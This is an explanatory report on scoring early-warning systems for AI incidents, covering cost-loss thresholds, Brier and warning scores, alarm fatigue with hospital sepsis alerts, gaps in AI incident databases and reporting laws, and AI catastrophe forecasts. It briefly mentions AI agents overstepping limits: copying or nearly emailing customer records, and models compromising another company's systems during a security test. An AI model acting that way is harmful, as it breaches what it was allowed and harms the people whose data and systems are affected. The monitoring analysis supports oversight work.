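The monitor achieves 56% of the possible saving at *L* = 50*C*, whereas following the persistence forecast achieves none because it costs the same as never inspecting.

The monitor's value is highest when *C*/*L* equals the base rate, here 1%. Richardson shows that this maximum equals Peirce's measure from the tornado dispute, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. On the quiet weeks, it is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. Peirce's measure is therefore the most that any user could gain from the warnings, and is a poor guide to their value for a user with a different *C*/*L*.

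Accuracy counts every error the same, which is right only in the top row, where an incident costs twice as much as an inspection. Few people who want early warning of AI incidents are likely to face those costs. Yet *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the relevant papers at two large machine-learning conferences in 2024 reported accuracy.

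Often nobody can estimate *L*. Forecasters of financial crises face this problem, and *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) handles it by having the policymaker state only how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm. That ratio is enough to set the threshold, which is 1/(1 + *m*) if a miss is *m* times as bad as a false alarm.

### When action is late or only partly works

If an inspection prevents only a share *k* of the loss, the threshold rises to *C*/(*kL*). With *k* at one half, acting on the monitor's warnings saves money only if *L* is more than about nine times *C*. At *L* = 50*C*, it saves 1,168*C* instead of 2,593*C*. The saving falls by more than half because the company still pays for all 257 inspections. At the same *L*, if inspections prevented less than about 9% of the loss, the company would do better to ignore the monitor.

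Delay also raises the break-even loss. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, study warnings of tipping points, at which part of the climate shifts abruptly to a new state. They subtract the time people need to decide and the time the action needs to take effect from the lead time. Suppose the monitor's warnings come at the start of each week, onsets are spread evenly over the week, and the company takes two days to decide and act. It can then prevent only five-sevenths of the onsets that the monitor catches, and the break-even loss rises from 4.5*C* to 6.3*C*.

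Du Plessis and colleagues want every warning to have a finite horizon, such as "within 20 years", so that it can be tested and people can work out what their actions would achieve in that time. *Mitigation* means trying to stop the event, and it fails if it comes too late or is too weak. *Adaptation* means limiting the damage if the event happens, so it can still help after mitigation has become impossible. For an AI deployment, rolling back a faulty update would be mitigation, and moving customer records out of the agent's reach would be adaptation. Mitigation and adaptation can need different thresholds and horizons, as can different decision-makers, so Du Plessis and colleagues recommend a dashboard with several settings. They add that an action with benefits and no costs needs no warning, since people should take it anyway.

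Their default rule for choosing a threshold is less helpful. They call a threshold optimal if it brings the system as close as possible to the corner of the ROC plot where recall is 100% and the false alarm rate is zero, although they add that evaluators can weight errors by cost. Under this rule, the system in the running example should add the amber warnings, the lower level, which catch 30 more onsets but raise 924 more flags. Those extra flags save money only if *L* is more than about 31 times *C*, so a company for which an incident costs ten times as much as an inspection would lose money by following the rule.

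### The Brier score as an average over users

The cost-loss model also explains what the Brier score measures. Let *c* be a user's cost ratio, *C*/*L*, and count costs in units of *L*. When a system forecasts a probability *p*, users with *c* below *p* act and the others do not. If no event follows, each user who acted has wasted *c*. If the event happens, each user who did not act loses 1 instead of *c*, an excess of 1 − *c*. Adding up over users whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives

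no event: ∫₀ᵖ *c* d*c* = *p*²/2

event: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *p*)²/2

Both equal half the Brier score. A forecaster with a better Brier score therefore saves more money for this imaginary population of users. For half of these users, preparing for the event costs more than half of what they would lose from it.

Real users often have low cost ratios. Richardson lists values from studies of actual decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. In his example of European forecasts of heavy rain, an event with a base rate of 2%, the Brier skill score was only 0.06, yet users with low cost ratios could get up to about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

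The same thing happens to the monitor. On the at-risk set, its calibrated probabilities improve the Brier score by 13% over forecasting 1% for every deployment. Users with cost ratios above 22% would not act even on the monitor's flags, and they account for about 60% of the constant 1% forecast's score. If the average covers only ratios between 1% and 5%, where an incident costs 20 to 100 times as much as an inspection, the monitor cuts the excess cost by 53%.

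*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, avoids the problem by reporting value separately for a range of cost ratios. Flores and colleagues instead report a single number, averaged over the range that the user considers plausible. They move every forecast outside the range to its nearer end, compute the Brier score, and subtract the score that perfect forecasts would get if they were moved in the same way. The result is proportional to the average excess cost within the range.

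They tried this on predictions of breast cancer. American authorities disagree about whether a woman should take a preventive drug once her risk exceeds 1.66%, or only once it exceeds 2% or 3%. Of the four models compared, one that Flores and colleagues had trained with a 2% threshold in mind had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. When the score was restricted to thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, that model was the best, with an error about 18% lower. The restricted score can't distinguish between forecasts that are all below the range, or all above it, but this does no harm as long as the range includes every threshold somebody might use.

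The log score is another average over cost ratios, with weights proportional to 1/[*c*(1 − *c*)]. It gives a user with a ratio of 1% about 25 times the weight of one with a ratio of 50%. This suits rare and severe incidents better, but it also heavily weights ratios so small that no real user may have them.

### Graded warnings

A single threshold forces the same response to a small leak and a disaster. Many weather services therefore use coloured levels, which they read off a *risk matrix* with severity along one side and probability along the other. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, found that some of these matrices give perverse results. The UK Met Office's matrix, taken literally, puts the country under a permanent yellow warning, because some "unlikely" events earn a yellow and severe weather is always at least unlikely. (In practice the forecasters wait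 for some definite likelihood.)

Treating severity levels as separate categories causes another fault. Suppose a service issues a yellow warning when any category has a probability of at least 10%. A forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme weather triggers no warning, while a forecast of 11% for moderate weather alone triggers a yellow, although the first forecast is plainly more alarming. Taggart and Wilke instead use nested levels: "moderate or worse", "severe or worse", and "extreme".

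They illustrate their scoring method with an invented town on a river. At 3 metres the water covers a low road, and residents consider a miss as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 50%. At 4 metres a school must close, a miss is three times as bad, and the threshold is 25%. At 6 metres a third of the town is cut off, a miss is four times as bad, and the threshold is 20%. The town also judges the three decisions to matter in the ratio 1:3:10. The *warning score* is then

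WS = Σ *v*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢ is the weight of level *i* and *p*ᵢ its threshold. The term *s*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ for a false alarm, 1 − *p*ᵢ for a miss, and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. If a forecaster who passes one threshold has also passed those for the lower levels, the scores are:

| Warning issued | River peaks at 3.5 m | River peaks at 6.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 10.75 |
| Yellow | 0 | 10.25 |
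| Orange | 0.75 | 8 |
| Red | 2.75 | 0 |

A forecaster minimizes the expected score by issuing each warning level exactly when its probability reaches the threshold. The weights change how much each decision matters but not when to warn. Taggart and Wilke want forecasters to know the weights in advance.

A simulation of a million days of heat warnings compared four forecasters on a scale where lower scores are better. The first used the right thresholds and scored 0.0333. Two others had the same information, but one warned too readily and the other too reluctantly, and they scored 0.0350 and 0.0352. The fourth used the right thresholds but knew only the seasonal pattern, and scored 0.0984. Moderate errors in the thresholds thus raised the score by about 5%, while poorer information nearly tripled it. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who has to guess the costs of an AI incident when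 setting thresholds.

An AI company could set its levels by the number of records leaked, with an automatic check at the lowest level and a shutdown at the highest. The thresholds could also vary with lead time, as Taggart and Wilke allow, so that a warning issued a month ahead never rises above yellow.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

The cost-loss model assumes that people respond to every warning. In hospitals, where many systems issue warnings, staff may start to ignore them, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. A well-documented case is the first version of a model that the software company Epic supplied to hundreds of US hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

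In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported a test of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts for 6,971 patients, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Its AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says the company identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when clinicians intervened.

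About 12% of the alerted patients had sepsis, so doctors had to examine eight to find one case. That seems acceptable under the cost-loss rule because sepsis can kill, but an alert prevents little if the patient is already being treated. Only 183 of the sepsis patients the model flagged had not received antibiotics in time. Counting only those patients, doctors had to examine 38 people for each one they might have helped.

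The workload can also jump without any change to the threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

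Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, but staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours.

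Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* analyses the fable with a cost-loss table and suggests that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate the villagers' rationality. If a wolf costs 50 times as much as a run up the hill, the villagers should keep running even if 97% of the alarms are false. Designers of warning systems have to allow for how people actually respond to false alarms. At *L* = 50*C*, adding the amber warnings raises the monitor's total saving from 2,593*C* to 3,169*C*, provided that staff follow up every flag. If the extra flags led staff to skip more than about 18% of all flags at random, the company would be better off without the amber warnings. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes a similar loss of trust in its measure of value.

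### Catastrophic losses and alarm budgets

The rule of acting when the probability exceeds *C*/*L* seems absurd when the possible loss is enormous. If an incident could cost a million times as much as an inspection, the threshold is one in a million, and a cautious forecaster would put every deployment above it, so the warning system would add nothing. A milder version appears in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026), where a collapse costs so much more than closing a bridge that the warnings start while the risk is still low.

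If *L* really is more than 243 times *C*, the company in the running example should routinely inspect every deployment every week, whether or not there is a warning. Warnings would still help it decide on more expensive steps, such as a shutdown.

Rarity can also be a reason to warn less often. Warnings beat doing nothing only if the number of warnings per event is less than recall times *L*/*C*. If a system catches 1% of events and each event costs 50*C*, it must therefore issue fewer than one warning for every two events. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows that as events become extremely rare, recall usually falls towards zero, so a system that minimizes average losses must warn much less often than events occur.

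But a company that one bad month could ruin also cares about its largest losses, not just its average loss. Stephenson simulated months with a daily event risk of 1 in 30 and a cost ratio of 0.1. Average losses were lowest at a false alarm rate of 8%, where the system would catch about 47% of events. The largest monthly losses, measured by a high percentile, were lowest at a false alarm rate of 23%, where it would catch about 75%. Such a company therefore has reason to accept more false alarms than the simple rule allows, but not to keep the alarm on permanently.

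The most practical reply is that the team can inspect only so many deployments. If it can inspect five of the company's roughly 190 quiet deployments a week, it can't inspect more, however large *L* is. An evaluator can then compare systems at the same *alarm budget*, here five flags a week. Every system requires the same number of inspections, so the one that catches the most onsets is best whatever the value of *L*, and people can agree on which system to use even if they disagree widely about how bad an AI catastrophe would be. Flores and colleagues show that precision and recall at a fixed number of warnings always rank systems in the same order as their net benefit.

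A fixed weekly budget can hide a shortage of staff, however. If the company believes that an incident costs as much as 50 inspections, each amber flag is worth about 1.6 times the cost of following it up, so the company should hire more inspectors. A fixed budget is also too rigid when one faulty update breaks many deployments at once. Crude ways of saving staff attention can also make the warnings worse. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated silencing Epic's second model for eight hours after each alert. The AUROC of its individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis.

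A less costly first response avoids much of the difficulty because it justifies a lower threshold. Suppose an automatic log check costs a twentieth as much as an inspection and prevents half as many incidents. Running it on the amber deployments is worthwhile once *L* is more than about three times *C*, compared with 31 times for an inspection. Hospitals can similarly add flagged patients to a watchlist or have a nurse screen them. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest sending a short, rapid message first and a fuller assessment later.

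## Scoring against incomplete, late and altered incident records

The scores described so far require the evaluator to know which deployments had incidents. In the running example, the company learned of all 95 onsets in the week they happened. Public records of AI incidents omit many events, add others months late and change after publication, so a forecaster's score depends partly on who keeps the record and how.

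### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

The AI Incident Database, which supplied the yearly totals for the hackathon forecast, covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. Volunteers send in news articles, court filings and social media posts. Editors decide which reports to accept and which concern the same event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1,828.

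The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is larger, mostly automated and based entirely on news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident has led to harm, and a hazard plausibly could. The monitor held about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September, an increase of roughly 33 a day.

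Mengesha and colleagues found earlier in the year that more than a third of the entries were hazards. One hazard dated December 2 is Elon Musk's warning that AI could end humanity, so a forecast of "more AI hazards next week" could come true because a well-known person gave an interview.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become separate events. One entry is dated December 2, 2026, but it concerns Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which the company agreed to in 2025. An evaluator who used the entry dates would count the 2025 settlement as a new event.

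The two databases can make the same trend look very different. Mengesha and colleagues searched both for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while the OECD monitor had eight and 77. After they removed duplicates and general news stories from the OECD matches, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

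### What a rise in the count can mean

A count of recorded incidents is roughly the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If the count doubles, any of the three may have doubled. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Such conversations rose by two-thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. A forecaster who had predicted "more harm from chatbots" would have been right about the total, but wrong if they meant the risk per conversation.

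These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

The share of harms recorded can also change suddenly. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), who edits the AI Incident Database, describes searching the local press in Kosovo and working backwards after reports of AI-generated videos around an election there. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo, with dates going back to August 2025. An evaluator looking for onsets by country might find one in Kosovo that August, although the date may reflect only how far back the search went. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

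Discovering one incident can also prompt a search for others elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The record would show a sudden increase in incidents, even if some were months old.

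Press attention also varies over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news coverage into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of attention, some a shrinking share, and some only intermittent attention. If a theme dropped out of the news and later returned, it would look like an ending followed by an onset, even if the harm had never stopped.

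Specialist records have the same weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of incidents involving AI agents. Actual harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and spontaneous failures, but in only five of the 285 records of research demonstrations and responsibly disclosed weaknesses. The share of records with harm will therefore fall whenever researchers publish more demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues say nobody should estimate failure rates from their registry.

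### A test against California's collision reports

Abraham and colleagues tested how well the AI Incident Database reflects what happens on the road. They assigned each month of self-driving car incidents to one of their six phases:

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No known incidents |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, with no sustained growth |
| Rapid expansion | Incidents growing faster than use |
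| Endemic and unmitigated | A steady, high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | A steady level that safeguards have lowered |
| Rare and mitigated | Few and mild incidents, with working safeguards |

Each month's phase depended on how its count compared with the average and whether the count had been rising over three months. None of the 128 months fell into either "rare" phase, including "rare occurrence", the phase meant to give early warning.

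California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state reports had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, and shifting one by up to six months did not produce a statistically significant match.

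The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Abraham and colleagues count 85 months (although their dates span only 74). The database had no incidents in 46 of them, and California's reports put no month in the no-incident phase, so the two sources were bound to disagree in those 46 months. In the other 39, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The sources also differ in what they cover, since few newspapers report minor collisions. Still, scoring a forecast of self-driving collisions against the database would mostly test whether the forecast predicted news coverage.

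An algorithm for finding dates when the level of incidents shifted found five shifts in California's reports and three in the database, and only two of the dates matched. An evaluator relying on the database would have missed three real shifts and counted one that the state's reports do not show.

Abraham and colleagues then read the database's reports themselves, leaving out incidents outside California and those involving Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors. They identified three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo's cars in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. The shifts in California's reports nearest to the last two came in December 2021 and August 2023, so they had found two changes that the algorithm missed in the database, but dated them about six and two months late.

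This is modest evidence for expert judgment, because the readers wrote the study themselves, had also analysed California's reports, and were looking back after several years. A better test would give an independent panel only the news reports available each month and later compare its judgments with the state's data.

There is no official record of deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) to check against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, adjusting the counts for Google searches and for the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but the adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. A warning issued in January 2023 would therefore be scored as early using the raw counts, but as ten months late using the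 adjusted series.

Abraham and colleagues still found the shift when they varied their settings, but its date is less certain than that suggests. Popularity on GitHub is a crude measure of use. They link the shift to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, which both appear to date from 2023. They also found the shift using three years of later data that no forecaster had in March 2022.

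### When half of the onsets go unreported

Suppose that in the running example each onset has a 50% chance of entering the record, whether or not the monitor flagged it. On average, the record then contains 28.5 of the 57 onsets the monitor caught and 19 of the 38 it missed. Measured recall is still 60%, but precision falls from 22% to 11% because half of the correct warnings now look like false alarms. A calibrated forecast of 22% would appear twice as high as it should be. Lift stays at 22 because precision and the base rate of recorded onsets both halve.

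Now suppose that half of the onsets go unnoticed unless the monitor flags them, but that an engineer who follows up a flag always finds the incident. The record then contains all 57 hits and 19 of the 38 misses:

| Record | Onsets recorded | Recall | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95 | 60% | 22% | 22 |
| Half missing at random | 47.5 | 60% | 11% | 22 |
| Half missing unless flagged | 76 | 75% | 22% | 28 |

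If *R* is the true recall, *a* the share of flagged onsets that enter the record and *b* the share of unflagged ones, then

measured recall = *aR* / [*aR* + *b*(1 − *R*)]

If nobody ever notices an unflagged incident, *b* is zero and any system that catches at least one onset scores 100%. Even a system that flagged half of the quiet deployments at random would have a measured recall of 67%, although it would catch only half of the onsets.

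Selective reporting can also make the status quo look more predictable than it is. Suppose auditors mostly watch deployments that have failed before, so the record includes 90% of relapses but only 20% of other onsets. The rule that flags every deployment with a recent incident would then have a measured recall of 87% instead of its true 60%, because most of the onsets it misses go unrecorded.

Evaluators can estimate what the monitor misses by inspecting some deployments it did not flag. Choosing them at random gives an unbiased estimate, but five inspections a week would find only about one onset in 50 weeks. Inspecting deployments at the lower, amber warning level would find about eight, but evaluators would have to weight each discovery by how likely the inspectors were to choose that deployment, and would still know little about the rest.

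Comparing databases takes less work but is less reliable. If two independent searches find many of the same incidents, few are probably missing. But searches for AI incidents are not independent, since most rely on the same press coverage. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates from their 17 kinds of source, and warn that the overlap cannot show how many incidents were never disclosed.

Late reports cause the same problem temporarily. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to reporting delays for self-driving cars implies that about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days of the event, 74% within 90 days and 88% within a year. If the company's reports arrived at that pace, an evaluator who scored each week after 30 days would measure the monitor's precision at 13% instead of 22%. The most recent weeks would also appear to have unusually few incidents, which favours a forecast that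 nothing will happen.

Statisticians can correct for reporting delays by *nowcasting*, which estimates the final count from the reports received so far. This helps when forecasting a total, but it can't show which deployments had the missing incidents, so the evaluator still doesn't know which warnings were right. Waiting a fixed time before scoring is simpler, but a company that waits a year may be scoring a system it has already replaced.

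### Warnings that prevent the incident

A warning is most useful when someone acts on it and the incident never happens. In the record, that warning looks like a false alarm. The table shows what happens to the monitor's scores if inspections prevent some of the 57 onsets that it flags:

| Share of flagged onsets prevented | Onsets recorded | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 60% | 22% |
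| 50% | 66.5 | 43% | 11% |
| 90% | 43.7 | 13% | 2% |
| 100% | 38 | 0% | 0% |

When the company prevents more incidents by acting on the monitor's warnings, the monitor scores worse and the persistence forecast scores better. The persistence forecast misses only 38 onsets instead of 95, and it gets credit for predicting the quiet weeks that the warnings produced.

An evaluator can't tell from the record alone whether precision of 11% means that inspections prevented half of the incidents, that half went unreported, or that the warnings were poor.

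A *silent trial* avoids the problem because the company runs the monitor and stores its warnings, but shows them to nobody until the trial ends. In ten weeks it would see about 19 onsets. If the monitor flagged 11 of them, the 95% interval for its recall would run from about 33% to 80%, and the company would have let 11 incidents happen that it might have stopped. It could agree in advance to reveal the most serious warnings during the trial, but then the trial would provide no clean evidence about them. Testing the monitor on old records does not require withholding warnings, but its developers may have tuned it on the same data.

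A second remedy is to log who saw each warning, what they did and when. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent uses, and give investigators access on request. Such records could show whether an agent had already begun to copy customer data when an engineer stopped it. Public databases usually lack sensitive details such as the agent's written reasoning.

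Scoring only the warnings that nobody acted on can understate a system's precision, because staff usually act on the most alarming ones. Suppose the company inspects the 128 riskiest flags, which include 50 of the 57 onsets. The other 129 flags include only seven onsets, so their precision is 5%, compared with 22% for all flags.

Evaluators can also score *precursors*, which are earlier events that happen even when a response prevents the incident. A precursor for the agent that nearly emails customer records to a stranger might be an attempt that a filter blocks. On December 1, 2026, the OECD monitor listed AI-driven attacks on two Greek ministries as a hazard because defenders had stopped them before they did harm. Someone who had forecast an attack would deserve credit but would get none from a score based only on incidents.

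Precursors and harm may not rise together. A new model might make many clumsy attempts that the filter easily blocks, while a more capable one makes fewer attempts and succeeds more often. The filter's log also includes only the attempts it detected.

Randomly choosing which flags to act on gives the strongest evidence. Suppose the company acts on four-fifths of the flags and leaves the other 51 alone. About 11 of those 51 would have an onset, which gives a precision of 22%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Since each untreated flag represents five flags, the evaluator can also estimate that the monitor flagged about 55 onsets in total, close to the true 57. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of how many incidents the inspections prevent.

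No company should decide at random whether to act on a warning of catastrophe. It could instead choose at random between two reasonable responses, such as an immediate inspection and an automatic log check, or add random inspections just below the warning threshold, which would not reduce protection for any deployment. Either method would show whether the extra effort prevents incidents, but not what would have happened if the company had ignored its most serious warnings.

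### Labels that change after scoring

Incident labels can change after an evaluator has used them. In November 2024, the OECD began using language models to classify events, and it has been relabelling older entries the same way. Until that work is complete, a jump in the count around that date could reflect the new method.

Severity labels are especially unstable. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near matches, was 0.31. The tracker's team plans to use a newer language model to reclassify every report in the AI Incident Database. Reclassification could therefore change a forecast of "severe" incidents from wrong to right without any new information about the events.

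Conflict forecasters routinely work with records that are later corrected. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which supplied the death counts for the 2023–24 forecasting challenge, publishes provisional counts every month and a checked version once a year. The rankings of February 2025 must have used only provisional counts for the months being forecast. Later corrections could alter those rankings, especially where the scores were close. Corrections can also affect a no-change forecast in an unusual way, because they may change the last known value it repeated.

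Evaluators can limit the effect of incomplete or changing records by fixing a scoring date in advance, keeping a copy of the record from that date and publishing a second score after the main revisions. They should not update the forecasts to match the revised history, since the forecasters never saw it. The AI Incident Database is easy to copy because it offers a complete download, but Mengesha and colleagues could download only 100 results at a time from the OECD monitor. Whoever revises the labels should not know which cases the system flagged, because a warning may make an ambiguous event look more like an incident.

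### What mandatory reporting may change

AI has lagged behind other fields in reporting incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries and noted that nobody had yet introduced AI incident reporting on a wide scale. Several laws now require some reports, as Mengesha and colleagues describe them in 2026:

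| Law | Who must report | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (signed in 2025) | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A handful of frontier developers | Similar events to California's law |

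These laws may give regulators earlier and more complete records. They will help outside evaluators much less, because none requires authorities to publish the reports. California's rule for self-driving cars is more useful for scoring, since it covers minor collisions as well as serious ones and provides miles driven.

Companies may also avoid reporting incidents. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some of them a reason to, and that developers often cannot observe incidents involving models that anyone can download and run. They want reporting duties to extend to other companies in the supply chain, with common standards and a cheaper way to report. Abraham and colleagues suggest deadlines from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest, and legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. Near-miss reports would especially help scoring because they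 could show that a warning had prevented harm.

A new reporting duty can cause a rise in reports that looks like an onset. If reports from New York rise in 2027, a forecaster who predicted more incidents may be right only because the law took effect. Evaluators should start a new series when the rules change and continue the old one long enough to compare the two. Even with perfect compliance, a law limited to catastrophic harms and a few other serious events may provide too few cases to score a warning system.

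## Testing forecasts of events that have never happened

If a record contains no onsets, onset recall is undefined because it is zero divided by zero, and a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero gets a perfect Brier score. This applies to forecasts of an AI catastrophe and to forecasts of a new kind of failure before its first case. New kinds of failure do sometimes occur, however, and people can then check who expected them.

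### The AIRO dashboard

The Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, its weekly dashboard of AI risk forecasts, on September 11, 2026. The forecasters at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The institute takes the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks, and allows only one per family. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes the process. The headline figures are the medians of the four:

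| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | Any cause | Caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| By 2030 | 1.1% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 8.5% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 19% | 12.3% |

The models' forecasts of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged widely, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Human experts who answered a similar question in May and June gave 2%.

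AIRO also has forecasts of smaller harms, including those from cyber incidents and misaligned models. An incident can reach a severity threshold through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage. Because $220 billion in damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths, a cyberattack that killed nobody could pass the "100,000 deaths" threshold.

### What a quiet year can show

Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe within 12 months, another gives 1%, and nothing happens. Their Brier scores differ by only about 0.0001 (0.00000001 versus 0.0001), even though the second forecaster's estimate was 100 times as high.

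A quiet year had a probability of 99.99% on the first forecast and 99% on the second, so it favors the first by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01 to 1. After *n* independent quiet years, the odds are (0.9999/0.99)ⁿ. They reach 20 to 1 when

*n* = ln 20 / ln(0.9999/0.99) ≈ 301

The wait depends on how far apart the two forecasts are:

| Forecast compared with 0.01% | Quiet years needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
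|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,300 |
| 0.02% | about 30,000 |

The gap is wider on the log score than on the Brier score, at about 0.01 a year, but switching to the log score can't shorten the wait, because odds of 20 to 1 equal a log score lead of 3.0. Weekly updates don't help much either, because two 12-month forecasts made a week apart share 51 of their 52 weeks. A year of updates therefore adds 52 forecasts but only about one year of new evidence.

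A single catastrophe would favor a forecast of 1% a year over one of 0.01% by 100 to 1, enough to offset the evidence from about 460 years without a catastrophe.

The company in the running example can test its forecasts much more easily than forecasters of a global catastrophe, who have only one world to observe. The company's 200 deployments give it 200 trials a week, so it could collect 300 non-events within two weeks, though they might not be fully independent. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) in a 2022 tournament put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. AIRO's figure is 47 times as high. If 2030 ends without a catastrophe, that will favor the superforecasters' estimate over AIRO's by 1.005 to 1.

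### Whether skill on ordinary questions carries over

Because AIRO can't be validated against outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post cites the models' record on other questions. The evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark the institute runs, and appears in its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Roughly half of the benchmark consists of "dataset" questions generated automatically from series such as share prices and conflict records. The rest are "market" questions taken from prediction platforms. In July 2026 a system from the company Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41) and ranked above them on market questions.

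Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and the institute itself says the results fit parity better than victory. It also last polled the superforecasters in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to cover the time since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

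More recent comparisons also suggest that the gap between professional forecasters and bots is small. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the bots had trailed by 20 points.

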